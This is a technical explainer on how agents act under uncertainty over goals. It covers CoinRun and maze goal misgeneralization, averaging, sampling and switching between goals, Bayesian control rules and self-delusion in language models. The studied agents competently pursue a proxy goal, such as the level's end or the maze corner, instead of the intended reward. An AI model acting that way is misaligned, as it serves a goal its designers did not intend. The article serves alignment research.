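# Acting on a mixture over goals: averaged values, sampled goals and switching by context

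## Goals that agree in training and part later, and three ways to act on them

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent acts in an environment, a reward signal scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. But the scores cover only the situations that came up in training. Pursuing any of several different goals may have earned the same score there, in which case the training data do not determine which of these goals the agent will pursue in a new situation. Researchers often describe the result as a probability distribution over goals. It is not obvious how an agent with such a distribution would behave, because there is more than one way to act on several goals and the probabilities can mean more than one thing.

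A goal here is a function that scores outcomes or courses of action; "utility function" and "reward function" mean the same thing. For example, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a goal as a function that assigns a number to every step from one state, through an action, to the next state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of observations and actions. A goal ranks policies, but the same policy can rank highest under many goals, so watching what an agent does is rarely enough to identify its goal. A goal attributed to an agent also need not correspond to anything inside it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well, and allows that the same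 behaviour may be consistent with several goals.

A posterior is the set of probabilities that a Bayesian reasoner assigns to hypotheses after seeing the training data. The reasoner multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the products so that they sum to one. If two hypotheses fit the data equally well, their posterior odds equal their prior odds.

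### The coin and the right-hand end

The standard illustration is CoinRun, a simple platform game that first appeared in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the level. Only the coin gives reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them with the coin in a random place. The agents were as skilful as before, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Such an agent still bumps into the coin fairly often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and found that it got the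 coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%.

Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in every training level, so the data contained no evidence against either goal. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define this situation exactly in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if, under every distribution of situations used in training, the two goals have the same set of optimal policies. They prove that if the goals differ greatly in other situations, and the training method may return any agent that is optimal in training, then it may return one that competently pursues the wrong goal off-distribution, meaning in situations unlike those seen in training. The proof shows only that this can happen and doesn't estimate how likely it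 is.

The two goals do not have to agree perfectly in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if some policy that is best for the substitute goal does clearly worse on the true goal. Real training stops slightly short of the optimum. With total reward scaled from 0 to 1, a policy that pursues the substitute goal can still count as good enough if distinguishing levels make up no larger a share of training than that shortfall. In practice, though, even a small share of these levels helps a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, their agents pursued it far more reliably in the test.

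When several goals fit the training data equally well, something other than the data must determine which one the network learns. Shah and colleagues suggest two possible factors: the network's inductive biases, which make some functions easier to learn than others, and random effects such as the starting values of its parameters. Training history matters too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that goals learnt early can persist through later training on a different goal. Sometimes a whole range of goals fits the data. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent learnt to gather apples, and shields against monsters, in episodes so short that monsters were almost always present. Any goal from "always prefer shields" to "prefer shields while there are monsters" would have done well. In longer episodes, after the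 monsters had gone, the agent's behaviour fell somewhere in the middle of that range.

### One level, three routes

A mixture over goals is a list of goals with non-negative weights that sum to one. Let goal C be reaching the coin, with weight 0.6, and goal R be reaching the right-hand end, with weight 0.4. Both goals fit the training data perfectly, so if these weights are a posterior, they are also the prior. That prior might reflect a guess about which goal a network learns more easily.

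In a new level, the agent starts in the middle, with the coin to its left. It can go left, go right, or take a third route that serves both goals fairly well.

| Route | Score for C | Score for R | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Middle | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The scores are stipulated, on the assumption that a point for C is worth as much as a point for R. One way to make sense of this assumption is to read the scores as chances of success, so that the middle route reaches the coin 70% of the time and reaches the end 70% of the time.

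Averaging means choosing the action with the highest weighted average value across the goals. Here the agent picks the action *a* that maximises 0.6 × C(*a*) + 0.4 × R(*a*), which is the middle route, with a value of 0.7. An agent that cared only about the coin would go left, and one that cared only about the right-hand end would go right, so the averaging agent takes a route that is best for neither goal.

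Compromises of this kind arise easily when there are more than two options. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) gives an example based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit a group of people unless the agent intervenes. The agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two bystanders, or do nothing. A utilitarian theory, which counts all harms, scores these options at −1, −2 and minus the number of people in the group. A theory that counts only harms the agent causes scores them at −4, −1 and 0. With ten people on the track and equal weights, the averages are −2.5, −1.5 and −5, so the agent diverts the trolley, even though neither theory scores that option highest.

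The averaging agent compromises only if the middle route in the coin level scores high enough. If that route scored 0.5 for each goal instead of 0.7, its average would fall below the 0.6 for going left. The agent would then go left every time, and goal R would get nothing despite its weight of 0.4.

Committed sampling means drawing one goal with probability equal to its weight and pursuing it for the whole run. The agent draws C and goes left with probability 0.6, or draws R and goes right with probability 0.4, and it never takes the middle route. Its expected average value is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, compared with 0.7 for the middle route. In this level, committed sampling does worse on both goals, since the expected value before the draw is 0.6 under C and 0.4 under R, while the middle route gives 0.7 under each.

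Redrawing means sampling a new goal at every step or every choice. For a single choice of route, it can't be told apart from committed sampling. Over two levels of the same kind, a committed agent goes the same way twice, while an agent that redraws at each level goes opposite ways with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. An agent that redraws at every step within a level may set off towards the coin and turn round before reaching it. Even three draws in a row have only a 0.28 chance of all agreeing.

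Switching means using a fixed rule to choose which goal to pursue in each context, such as "go for the coin if it is close, otherwise head right". An agent with this rule always goes left when the coin is near and right when it is far away, and never looks for a route that serves both goals. The weights don't affect the choice. At most, they describe how often each context comes up.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, calls averaging and switching "weighted" and "if-else" compromises, and illustrates the difference with a company. The company maximises profit, but its staff would turn to disaster relief if a disaster struck in front of them. Under a weighted compromise, it would give away part of its profits every year, or at least prepare for a disaster nearby. This company does neither. It switches goals only when such a disaster strikes, and until then it passes up cheap chances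 to help.

Counting how often an agent pursues each goal doesn't show whether it is switching or sampling. If the coin is close in 60% of levels, an agent that switches goes left 60% of the time, just as a sampling agent does. But context predicts the choice only if the agent switches. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tested this on a network from Langosco and colleagues' work. During training the network had always found a piece of cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues took about 5,000 mazes in which the two paths divide and tried to predict the choice from three distances: from the corner to the cheese, and from the dividing point to the cheese both in steps and in a straight line. They were right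 82.4% of the time, against 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. If the network had drawn its goal with the same odds in every maze, the distances would not have helped, so context clearly matters here. The remaining errors could come from features that the prediction left out or from real randomness in the network, and the accuracy figure doesn't show which.

### What a weight of 0.6 can mean

The same pair of numbers can describe three different situations. In the first, the weights express an observer's uncertainty about which goal a trained network has. For example, Kokotajlo and two co-forecasters each estimated the probability that getting rewarded would feature prominently in the goals of Agent-3, an imagined future AI system. They answered 50%, 5% and 20%. These numbers express the forecasters' uncertainty, because a single system cannot have all three as its own weights.

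An observer can be uncertain in this way about an agent that has one definite goal, as happened in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues suspected that their agent had learned to move right, but its behaviour also fitted the goal of moving to the wall at the end of the level. To test this, they made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. An observer could reasonably have thought the two goals equally likely beforehand, but the agent was not alternating between them. If it had picked one of the two at even odds in each episode, the chance of 114 identical results would have been about 5 in 10^35.

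However, the training method also used a critic, a second component that estimates how well things are going but does not choose actions. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall. The definite goal therefore belongs to the part of the system that acts, and it should be clear which part a claim about "the network's goal" refers to.

This matters for prediction. An observer who is 60% sure that an agent pursues C alone, and otherwise thinks that it pursues R alone, should expect it to go left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4, and should give the middle route no chance. Those are the odds of committed sampling, although the agent itself draws nothing. If anything made a draw, it was the training process, through the random starting values that Shah and colleagues mention. It would therefore be a mistake to go from "our posterior is split between two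 goals" to "the agent will compromise between them". (A posterior over policies needs its own calculation, because there the weights apply to action probabilities.)

In the second situation the uncertainty is the agent's own. A credence is a weight that expresses belief about which goal is correct and that evidence can change. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, gave a simulated robot credences of this sort. Their robot treats the reward function that its designer wrote down as evidence about what the designer wanted, and works out a posterior over the possible true rewards:

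P(*w* | designed reward) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β *w*·φ) / Z(*w*)

Here *w* lists how much a candidate reward values each feature of the terrain, φ records how much of each feature the robot meets when it follows the designed reward in training, β is how competent the designer is, and Z(*w*) is a normalising term. If training contained no lava, the entry for lava in φ is zero, so the evidence does not distinguish between possible values for lava. The robot therefore stays as unsure about lava as it was at the start, whereas a robot that took the designed reward literally would drive straight through it.

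Armstrong and colleagues did something similar for CoinRun, using a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI. The algorithm used unlabelled images from the new levels to produce two candidate rewards, which corresponded to the coin and the right-hand end. An agent that maximised the average of the two, which they call "prudent", got the coin in 65.42% of levels. In another version, a person chose which of two pictures showed the correct reward, and an agent then trained on the coin reward alone got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The person's answer raised the weight on the coin from one half to one, as evidence should change a credence. These figures cover only the coin, so they do not show how well the prudent agent served the other goal.

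In the third situation, the agent gives each goal a fixed weight that expresses how much it cares about that goal. The weight does not express uncertainty, so evidence does not change it. Kokotajlo's example is a person who gives 10% of their income to charity while also wanting a family and a career. That person does not think charity has a 10% chance of being the one correct goal, so there is no such hypothesis for a discovery to confirm or refute.

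In the coin level, an averaging agent takes the middle route whether 0.6 and 0.4 are its credences in the two goals or fixed weights on them. The two kinds of agent behave differently if they can ask, before moving, which goal is correct. The agent with credences expects to hear "C" with probability 0.6 and go left, or "R" with probability 0.4 and go right, and it scores 1 by the correct goal either way. Without the answer it expects 0.7, so it should be willing to give up as much as 0.3 to ask. The agent with fixed weights would take the middle route whatever it heard, so the answer is worth nothing to it.

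A weight can be a credence even if it stays constant. Ecoffet and Lehman fix their weights throughout each run, but they mean them as degrees of belief in moral theories, of which perhaps only one is true. *Why Maximize Expected Choice Worthiness?* (2018) makes a philosophical case for averaging over such beliefs when a decision-maker is unsure which moral view is right, provided that the views' values are in comparable units. C and R easily meet that condition because their scores came from a table, but Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that utilitarianism and its rivals can meet it.

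## How a Bayesian posterior over policies behaves when it acts

The averaging agent in the coin level applies its weights to scores. A Bayesian reasoner can apply the same weights to policies instead, and the behaviour that results is quite different. Each hypothesis *k* is then a complete policy Pₖ, which gives the probability of each action *a* after each history *h*. The posterior mixture policy combines them:

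P(*a* | *h*) = Σₖ wₖ(*h*) Pₖ(*a* | *h*)

The weight wₖ(*h*) is the posterior probability of hypothesis *k* after history *h*, and the weights always sum to one.

Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, derive this formula from a design problem. A designer has a tailor-made system for each of several environments but does not know which environment the agent will face. The designer wants a single agent whose actions and predictions stay as close as possible, on average, to those of the right tailor-made system. If closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, the mixture is the solution. Ortega and Braun then reject the mixture as a way of acting because of a problem that appears only over several steps.

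### A single action

In the coin level, the policy for goal C goes left with probability 1 and the policy for goal R goes right with probability 1. The mixture therefore goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. It never takes the middle route, even though that route has the highest average value, because neither policy takes it and the formula doesn't include values. The policy for C encodes that left is best for reaching the coin, but not that the middle route is nearly as good.

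Sampling an action from the mixture is the same as drawing a hypothesis and following it. If we draw hypothesis *k* with probability wₖ and then draw an action from Pₖ, the probability of action *a* is the sum, over all hypotheses, of wₖ times the probability that Pₖ produces *a*, which is the formula above. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, point out that this is Thompson sampling. The method goes back to Thompson's 1933 paper on testing two drugs, which suggested giving each drug to a share of patients equal to the current probability that it is the better one.

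### When the agent's own actions count as evidence

Now suppose that the agent reaches its destination in several steps and can go left or right at each. The weights depend on the history, and the history includes the agent's own actions. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the latest action, then rescales. After one step left, the weight on C is

0.6 × 1 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0) = 1

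All the weight has moved to C, so every later step also goes left. Over the whole run, the agent heads for the coin with probability 0.6 and for the right-hand end with probability 0.4. This looks just like committed sampling, but the random first step determined the goal, instead of a separate draw at the start.

With noisy policies, the mixture takes a little longer to commit to one policy. Let the policy for C go left with probability 0.9 and the policy for R with probability 0.1. The mixture first steps left with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If it goes left, the weight on C rises to 0.54 / 0.58, or about 0.93, and a second step left raises it to 0.99. A step left followed by a step right returns the weight to 0.6.

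The match with committed sampling is exact even here. An agent that draws a goal once and then follows its noisy policy takes two steps left with probability 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.49. The mixture goes left with probability 0.58 and then, with its new weights, with probability 0.845, and the product is again 0.49. In general, when one multiplies the mixture's probabilities step by step, each rescaling factor cancels and the result is

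Σₖ wₖ × Pₖ(first action) × Pₖ(second action) × …

with each later probability conditional on the history so far. This holds as long as the hypotheses differ only over the agent's policy and agree about how the environment responds. It also depends on memory. If the history is wiped at the end of each level, the weight returns to 0.6 and the agent in effect draws a new goal for the next level.

### When they count as interventions

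Ortega and colleagues use a problem they call prize-or-frog to explain what can go wrong. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Someone then builds a probabilistic model from records of the expert's play that leave out where the prize was.

The model forecasts the expert correctly. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert has opened a box, it predicts a prize with certainty. When the model chooses in the expert's place, it picks a box at random but updates on that choice as if the expert had made it. It therefore predicts a prize with certainty again, although the true chance is one half. The expert's choice carried information about the prize because the expert knew where it was, but the model's random choice carries none. Ortega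 and colleagues call this mistake a self-delusion.

Their remedy uses the *do* operator from the theory of causal inference. Conditioning on an action *a* treats it as something that happened for the usual reasons, so that it says something about those reasons. Writing do(*a*) treats the action as set from outside, which cuts the link from the hidden variable to the action. The probability that each hypothesis gave to the agent's own action then drops out of the update, and only the observations *o* move the weights:

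wₖ ∝ P(*k*) × P(*o*₁ | *k*, *a*₁) × P(*o*₂ | *k*, *a*₁, *o*₁, *a*₂) × …

The agent's actions still help it interpret its observations. Opening box 1 is not in itself evidence about where the prize is, but if the agent opens box 1 and finds a frog, it can conclude that the prize is in box 2.

Ortega and Braun call the resulting way of acting the Bayesian control rule. The agent draws a hypothesis with probability equal to its current weight, takes an action from that hypothesis's policy, updates the weights on what it observes, and draws again. In *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, Ortega and Braun (2013) give the intuition that an agent can be surprised by its observations but not by actions it chose itself.

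The difference can be large. In Ortega and Braun's 2009 experiment, one of two candidate systems produced the action 1 with probability 0.9 and predicted an observation of 1 with probability 0.6. The other favoured 0 to the same degree in both cases. When the agent's own actions counted as evidence, each action shifted the odds between the systems by a factor of 9, while each observation shifted them by a factor of only 1.5. The mixture that counted its own actions settled on the wrong system in some runs, while the control rule found the right one in every run.

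Ortega and colleagues saw the same pattern in a multi-armed bandit, here a row of five slot machines, or arms. The best arm paid out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The model was based on an expert who pulled the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. When past actions counted as evidence, the agent ended up mostly pulling a wrong arm in two of the three runs shown. In one of these, it pulled the same bad arm 19 times out of 20 and won five times. When past actions counted as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

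The failures did not correct the mistake because each pull raised the odds that the arm was the best by more than the failure lowered them. Each pull multiplies those odds, compared with any other arm, by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. A pull that doesn't pay divides them by 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. An agent that counts both the pull and the failure as evidence therefore doubles the odds each time it pulls the arm and loses.

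The control rule converges on the right policy only if the true environment is among the hypotheses and the agent can recover from early mistakes. Ortega and Braun also require that hypotheses which keep making the same predictions lead to the same policy. The coin level violates this last condition, because "the goal is the coin" and "the goal is the right-hand end" predict the same obstacles, walls and movements but lead to opposite routes. If the agent sees no reward or other sign of which goal is correct, its weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

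If the agent's own actions don't count as evidence, it redraws a policy from the same weights at every step. With deterministic policies, it then moves left three times in a row with probability 0.6³, or about 0.22, compared with 0.6 when its actions do count. With the noisy policies, the probability of moving left ten times in a row is about 0.4%, compared with 21%. An agent that changes direction so often may take a long time to get anywhere. If it saw a score counter rise when it touched the coin, the weight on C would rise too, and it would go for coins more consistently.

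### Whether this is an error when the hidden variable is the goal

In prize-or-frog, the hidden variable is a fact about the world. Whether the same reasoning applies to goals depends on what the weights mean.

Suppose that 0.6 is the agent's credence that its designer wanted it to reach the coin. What the designer wanted is also a fact about the world, and it is unrelated to a step the agent chose at random. If the agent went from 0.6 to 1 after such a step, it would become certain of what its designer wanted because of its own random choice. It would also see no more reason to ask which goal was correct. This is the prize-or-frog mistake again, and the control rule avoids it.

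Suppose instead that a trained network has one definite goal and that 0.6 is somebody's credence about which goal it is. The network's goal helped to cause the step, so the step is good evidence of the goal. An observer who sees a slightly noisy network go left should raise their credence from 0.6 to 0.93. The network should make the same update if it can represent its own goals and is unsure of them, much as people learn what they care about by noticing what they do. Treating the step as an intervention would discard this evidence, and by the same reasoning observers could have learned nothing about the CoinRun agent's goal from its runs through the permeable wall.

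Another possibility is that the agent samples from the mixture and has no other goal underneath. Then, before the first step, there is no fact about whether it is really after the coin. Moving the weight to C is part of the rule by which the agent acts, and makes later steps agree with earlier ones. It neither corrects nor distorts a belief about the agent's goal before that step. The agent's predictions about its own behavior also come true, since an agent that has gone left and put all its weight on C will keep going left. The control rule therefore has no factual mistake to fix, and the choice between the two updates has to depend on how well each works.

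But an agent's forecasts of its own future actions can be wrong. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. A model learns from players who choose at random, then has to produce the moves of a player who wins.

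Among the random players, one in eight starts with a diamond and wins, and one in four starts with a heart and wins. The model therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time. Yet if it did start with a diamond, it would play two more, because every winner who started that way did. Its first move is too cautious because it is based on how the random players would have continued. Douglas and colleagues call this "predictor-policy incoherence".

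Repeatedly retraining the model on its own winning games removes the problem. In this game, each round doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, so the probability goes from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that this retraining converges to an optimal policy in any game with finitely many states, actions and steps and a win-or-lose reward, if the starting policy gives every action a nonzero probability.

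An agent may also have reason to treat its own actions as evidence about the outside world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose hypotheses each cover a whole "universe", including the agent itself and any other agents. After each action, these agents multiply the weight of each universe by the action's probability in that universe, a step that the control rule leaves out.

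The main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that regards its choice as evidence of what its copy will do can have reason to cooperate, while an agent that treats its choice as an intervention defects. This is an old dispute between evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that it would be the best news to learn you had taken, and causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best effects.

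If the two copies in the twin case run the same program, the case is a counterexample to Ortega and Braun's claim that past actions "do not provide any information about the environment". In prize-or-frog the claim holds, because nothing links the model's random choice to the position of the prize. An action is evidence about a hidden variable only if the process that produced the action is correlated with that variable. One update rule always treats actions as evidence and the other never does, whether or not this correlation exists.

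Meulemans and colleagues' best-case agent also chooses differently from the posterior mixture policy. It picks the action with the best expected results instead of sampling from its model of itself, and it uses its past actions only to sharpen its predictions. If its hypotheses include the true universe, its model of itself converges on what it actually does.

### Language models

A language model trained to predict human text is in a situation close to prize-or-frog. The people who wrote the text had knowledge, moods and aims that the text does not fully reveal. Each word the model produces becomes part of the history from which it predicts the next. Douglas and colleagues describe a model that is uncertain who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. The text now contains the statement that Maxwell is the author. In human writing, that would usually mean the writer knew,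 so the model continues as if it were true.

Two studies measured how a model's earlier turns affect its later answers. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long tasks and inserted errors into the record of their earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less susceptible. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) placed a "Yes" or "No" in a model's own earlier turn and found that it shifted the model's answer to a different question. A mixture over careful and careless writers would become less accurate as errors were added, as in the first study, because each error is evidence of a careless writer. A model that simply copies patterns from its context would do the same, so these results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

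Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the other text in the conversation already reveals the hidden information, because the model's own words then add almost nothing. Training on the model's own output also helps. Douglas and colleagues trained a small model on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. Ten digits of the code were the same in every game and five changed, but the experts always knew all 15. The model had to guess the five that changed, and it then wrongly predicted that the lock would open. After further training on its own games, with the failures marked, its predictions reflected its ignorance of those digits, and a measure of this delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18. It still had to guess the digits, so its success rate hardly changed, from 16% to 17%.

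### Four systems with the same weights

"A posterior over goals" can refer to at least four systems, and they behave differently in the coin level. The table assumes deterministic policies and weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

| System | In one level | In ten levels of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| One trained network, seen as a single draw | Left or right; an observer gives left a probability of 0.6 | The same way every time |
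| An ensemble that samples a member for each level | Left with probability 0.6, right with probability 0.4 | Left about six times, right about four |
| An ensemble that takes a weighted vote | Left | Left every time |
| A planner that maximises average value | Middle | Middle every time |

The single network contains no mixture, so running it again does not repeat the draw. To observe the 0.6 as a frequency, one would have to train many networks from different starting values and count how many go left. An ensemble keeps several trained networks and can use all of them. It can sample one member for each level, which makes it a committed sampler within that level, or it can redraw at every step.

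When an ensemble decides by majority vote, the 40% of its weight that favours the right-hand end has no effect on its action. The same is true of an agent that always takes the mixture's most probable action.

Averaging an ensemble's outputs is harder to classify, because the result depends on which outputs are averaged. A network typically computes a number for each action, called a logit, then exponentiates these numbers and rescales them into probabilities. Suppose each member's logits are ten times its scores for the three routes, so the member for C has logits of 10 for left, 0 for right and 7 for the middle. Averaging the members' probabilities gives the middle route a probability of about 5%, while averaging their logits first gives it about 71%. In the second case, the ensemble behaves much like a planner that averages values, because the logits still reflect that the middle route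 is a close second for both goals.

The planner starts from the scores. When the uncertainty is about the environment, Ortega and Braun describe planning as merging all possible environments into one "super-environment" and finding the policy with the highest expected utility there. They object that the computation this search requires grows exponentially with the number of steps. That is a practical reason to sample instead, though the search is trivial in the coin level.

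A planner can also use a mixture over policies as a forecast. Meulemans and colleagues describe an earlier design called Self-AIXI, which is uncertain of its own policy and uses a mixture to predict what it will do later. It then takes the action with the highest expected value given that prediction. The mixture only predicts actions, so this agent can take the middle route even if every policy in the mixture avoids it.

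### Hypotheses that switch

A hypothesis doesn't have to be a policy for one simple goal. "Go for the coin if it is close, otherwise head right" is also a complete policy, and it fits the original CoinRun training levels as well as the other two policies do. A single draw from the posterior can therefore be an agent that switches between goals.

Suppose the weights are 0.5 on always going for the coin, 0.3 on always going right and 0.2 on this switching rule. The mixture then goes left with probability 0.7 when the coin is close and 0.5 when it is far away. An experimenter who trained many networks would find that more of them go left when the coin is close, although only one network in five responds to distance. To find out whether a particular network switches, the experimenter has to test it at both distances.

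One step left near the coin now rules out the policy that always goes right, but leaves some doubt between the other two. The weight on the switching rule rises from 0.2 to 0.29, and the weight on the pure coin policy rises from 0.5 to 0.71. An agent that counts its own actions as evidence is then committed to going left in this level, but there is still a 29% chance that it will turn right the next time the coin is far away.

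### How closely training resembles a draw from the posterior

All of this treats a trained network as a draw from a Bayesian posterior, which is an approximation. An exact draw would involve choosing a network's parameters at random, checking whether the network fits the training data, and repeating until one does. The prior probability of a function is then the share of random parameter settings that produce it. Real training adjusts the parameters step by step with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant, and could favour some functions over others that take up just as much of the parameter space.

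*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) found that the two procedures agree quite well. Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks per setting on tasks with two possible labels, and counted how often each function appeared. They treated two networks as having the same function if both gave the same labels to a set of test examples. They then estimated each function's posterior probability with a method that is exact for infinitely wide networks. These probabilities ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Training nearly always produced functions from the tiny group with the highest probabilities, and even within this group, how often a function appeared correlated closely with its posterior probability. Smaller differences remained, which depended on factors such as batch size and optimiser.

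Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compared networks trained by gradient descent with typical random networks that make no mistakes on the training images. They used networks whose weights can take only two values, which made it possible to estimate the random networks' accuracy on new images. In their basic design, with 30 training images of handwritten digits, a typical random network was right 28.5% of the time and a trained network 58.7%. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%, so the gap shrank from 30.2 points to 13.5. It generally shrank with more data in their other designs too. With few data, training picks out networks that are far from typical of the posterior.

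Training an agent on millions of levels does not guarantee that the approximation is good. More images narrow down how a network can label new images of the same kind, but more levels with the coin at the right-hand end do not help separate the two goals. The bias of the training method can therefore affect the choice between them as much as it could at the start. Neither study tested networks in situations where two goals lead to different actions.

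The effect of training order is another reason for doubt. If the examples are independent given the hypothesis, their order doesn't affect a Bayesian posterior. But Brown and Young found that early goals can persist through later training on a different goal, which is hard to reconcile with this.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think it "likely false" that training samples from the posterior exactly. They find it more reasonable to claim only that the chance of ending up in a given region of well-fitting networks is proportional to the region's share of the prior. This weaker claim would be enough for many purposes here. For example, predicting how many networks will pursue the coin requires only the total probability of all the regions where networks do so. But nobody has measured those regions for CoinRun's two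 goals, so a figure such as 0.6 can't yet come from theory. Training many agents and counting how many pursue the coin gives a direct estimate. With 100 agents and a true share of 60%, the standard error would be about five percentage points.

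## Maximising the averaged value of several goals

The planner that takes the middle route in the coin level behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is the weighted sum of C and R, which scores the three routes 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7. Any averaging agent likewise behaves like an agent with one goal if its weights are fixed and it will get no further evidence about its goals.

### Why the average is a single goal

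Let Uₖ be the goals, wₖ their weights, and P(*x* | π) the probability of outcome *x* if the agent follows policy π. The average value of the policy is

Σₖ wₖ Σₓ P(*x* | π) Uₖ(*x*) = Σₓ P(*x* | π) Σₖ wₖ Uₖ(*x*)

The two sides add up the same terms in a different order. The left side is the weighted average of the goals' expected values. The right side is the expected value of one function, U\*(*x*) = Σₖ wₖ Uₖ(*x*), so a policy that maximises one side also maximises the other. The proof assumes that the weights are the same in every outcome and that every goal is evaluated with the same probabilities P.

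Such an agent's choices therefore don't show that it has several goals or reflect how uncertain it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in an appendix that "planning in expectation" over a distribution of rewards is the same as planning with the mean reward. Suppose their robot assigns equal probability to a square of lava being worth −10 or +10. The mean is 0, so the robot treats lava like ground known to be worth nothing, and drives across if that is the shortest way. The researchers wanted the uncertainty to affect the plan, so they used a worst-case rule instead.

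The single goal can be more complicated than the goals that make it up. Suppose C discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step and R by 0.99. For rewards ten steps ahead, the effective weights are 0.6 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.21 on C and 0.4 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.36 on R. The summed goal therefore favours C early on and R later. To follow this plan, the agent has to keep track of how long ago it started. If it reset the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 at every step, it would keep putting R off. The general result is in the title of *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023). A non-Markovian reward depends on more of the history than the current state and action.

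### Weights that move

If the weights are credences and the agent may receive evidence, the proof still works, but the fixed weight wₖ becomes wₖ(*x*), the posterior weight of goal *k* given what the agent observes in outcome *x*. The result is still a single function, but it scores the route and the evidence together. For example, if the agent can ask which goal is correct, "heard C and went left" scores 1 and "heard C and went right" scores 0.

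A different change is needed if the components disagree about facts as well as goals. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) works out how a machine should act for two owners with different beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the answer with a robot that has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

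If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed weights lead to the second policy. With weight *r* on Alice, giving her everything scores 30*r*, giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − *r*), and an equal split scores 20. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot therefore gives it all to Alice if *r* is above 2/3, gives it all to Bob if *r* is below 1/3, and splits it if *r* is in between. Breaking ties by colour at exactly 1/3 or 2/3 doesn't help, because one of the two still expects no more than 20.

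The solution is to let the weights change with the observations:

weight on party *j* ∝ wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations | do(actions))

The robot multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party's beliefs gave to what the robot has seen. If the weights start equal, seeing a red cake changes them to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for the other party. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, and splitting it scores 20. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one party without being worse for the other, exactly when it follows this rule from some starting weights. The robot must also use each party's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that party.

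The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, but a red cake is not evidence that Alice's goal is correct. The update settles a bet that both were glad to make beforehand, though Bob may regret it once he sees the cake. Small differences in predictive success compound. If Alice assigns each observation a probability of 0.9 and Bob assigns it 0.8, the odds move in her favour by a factor of about 10.5 after 20 observations.

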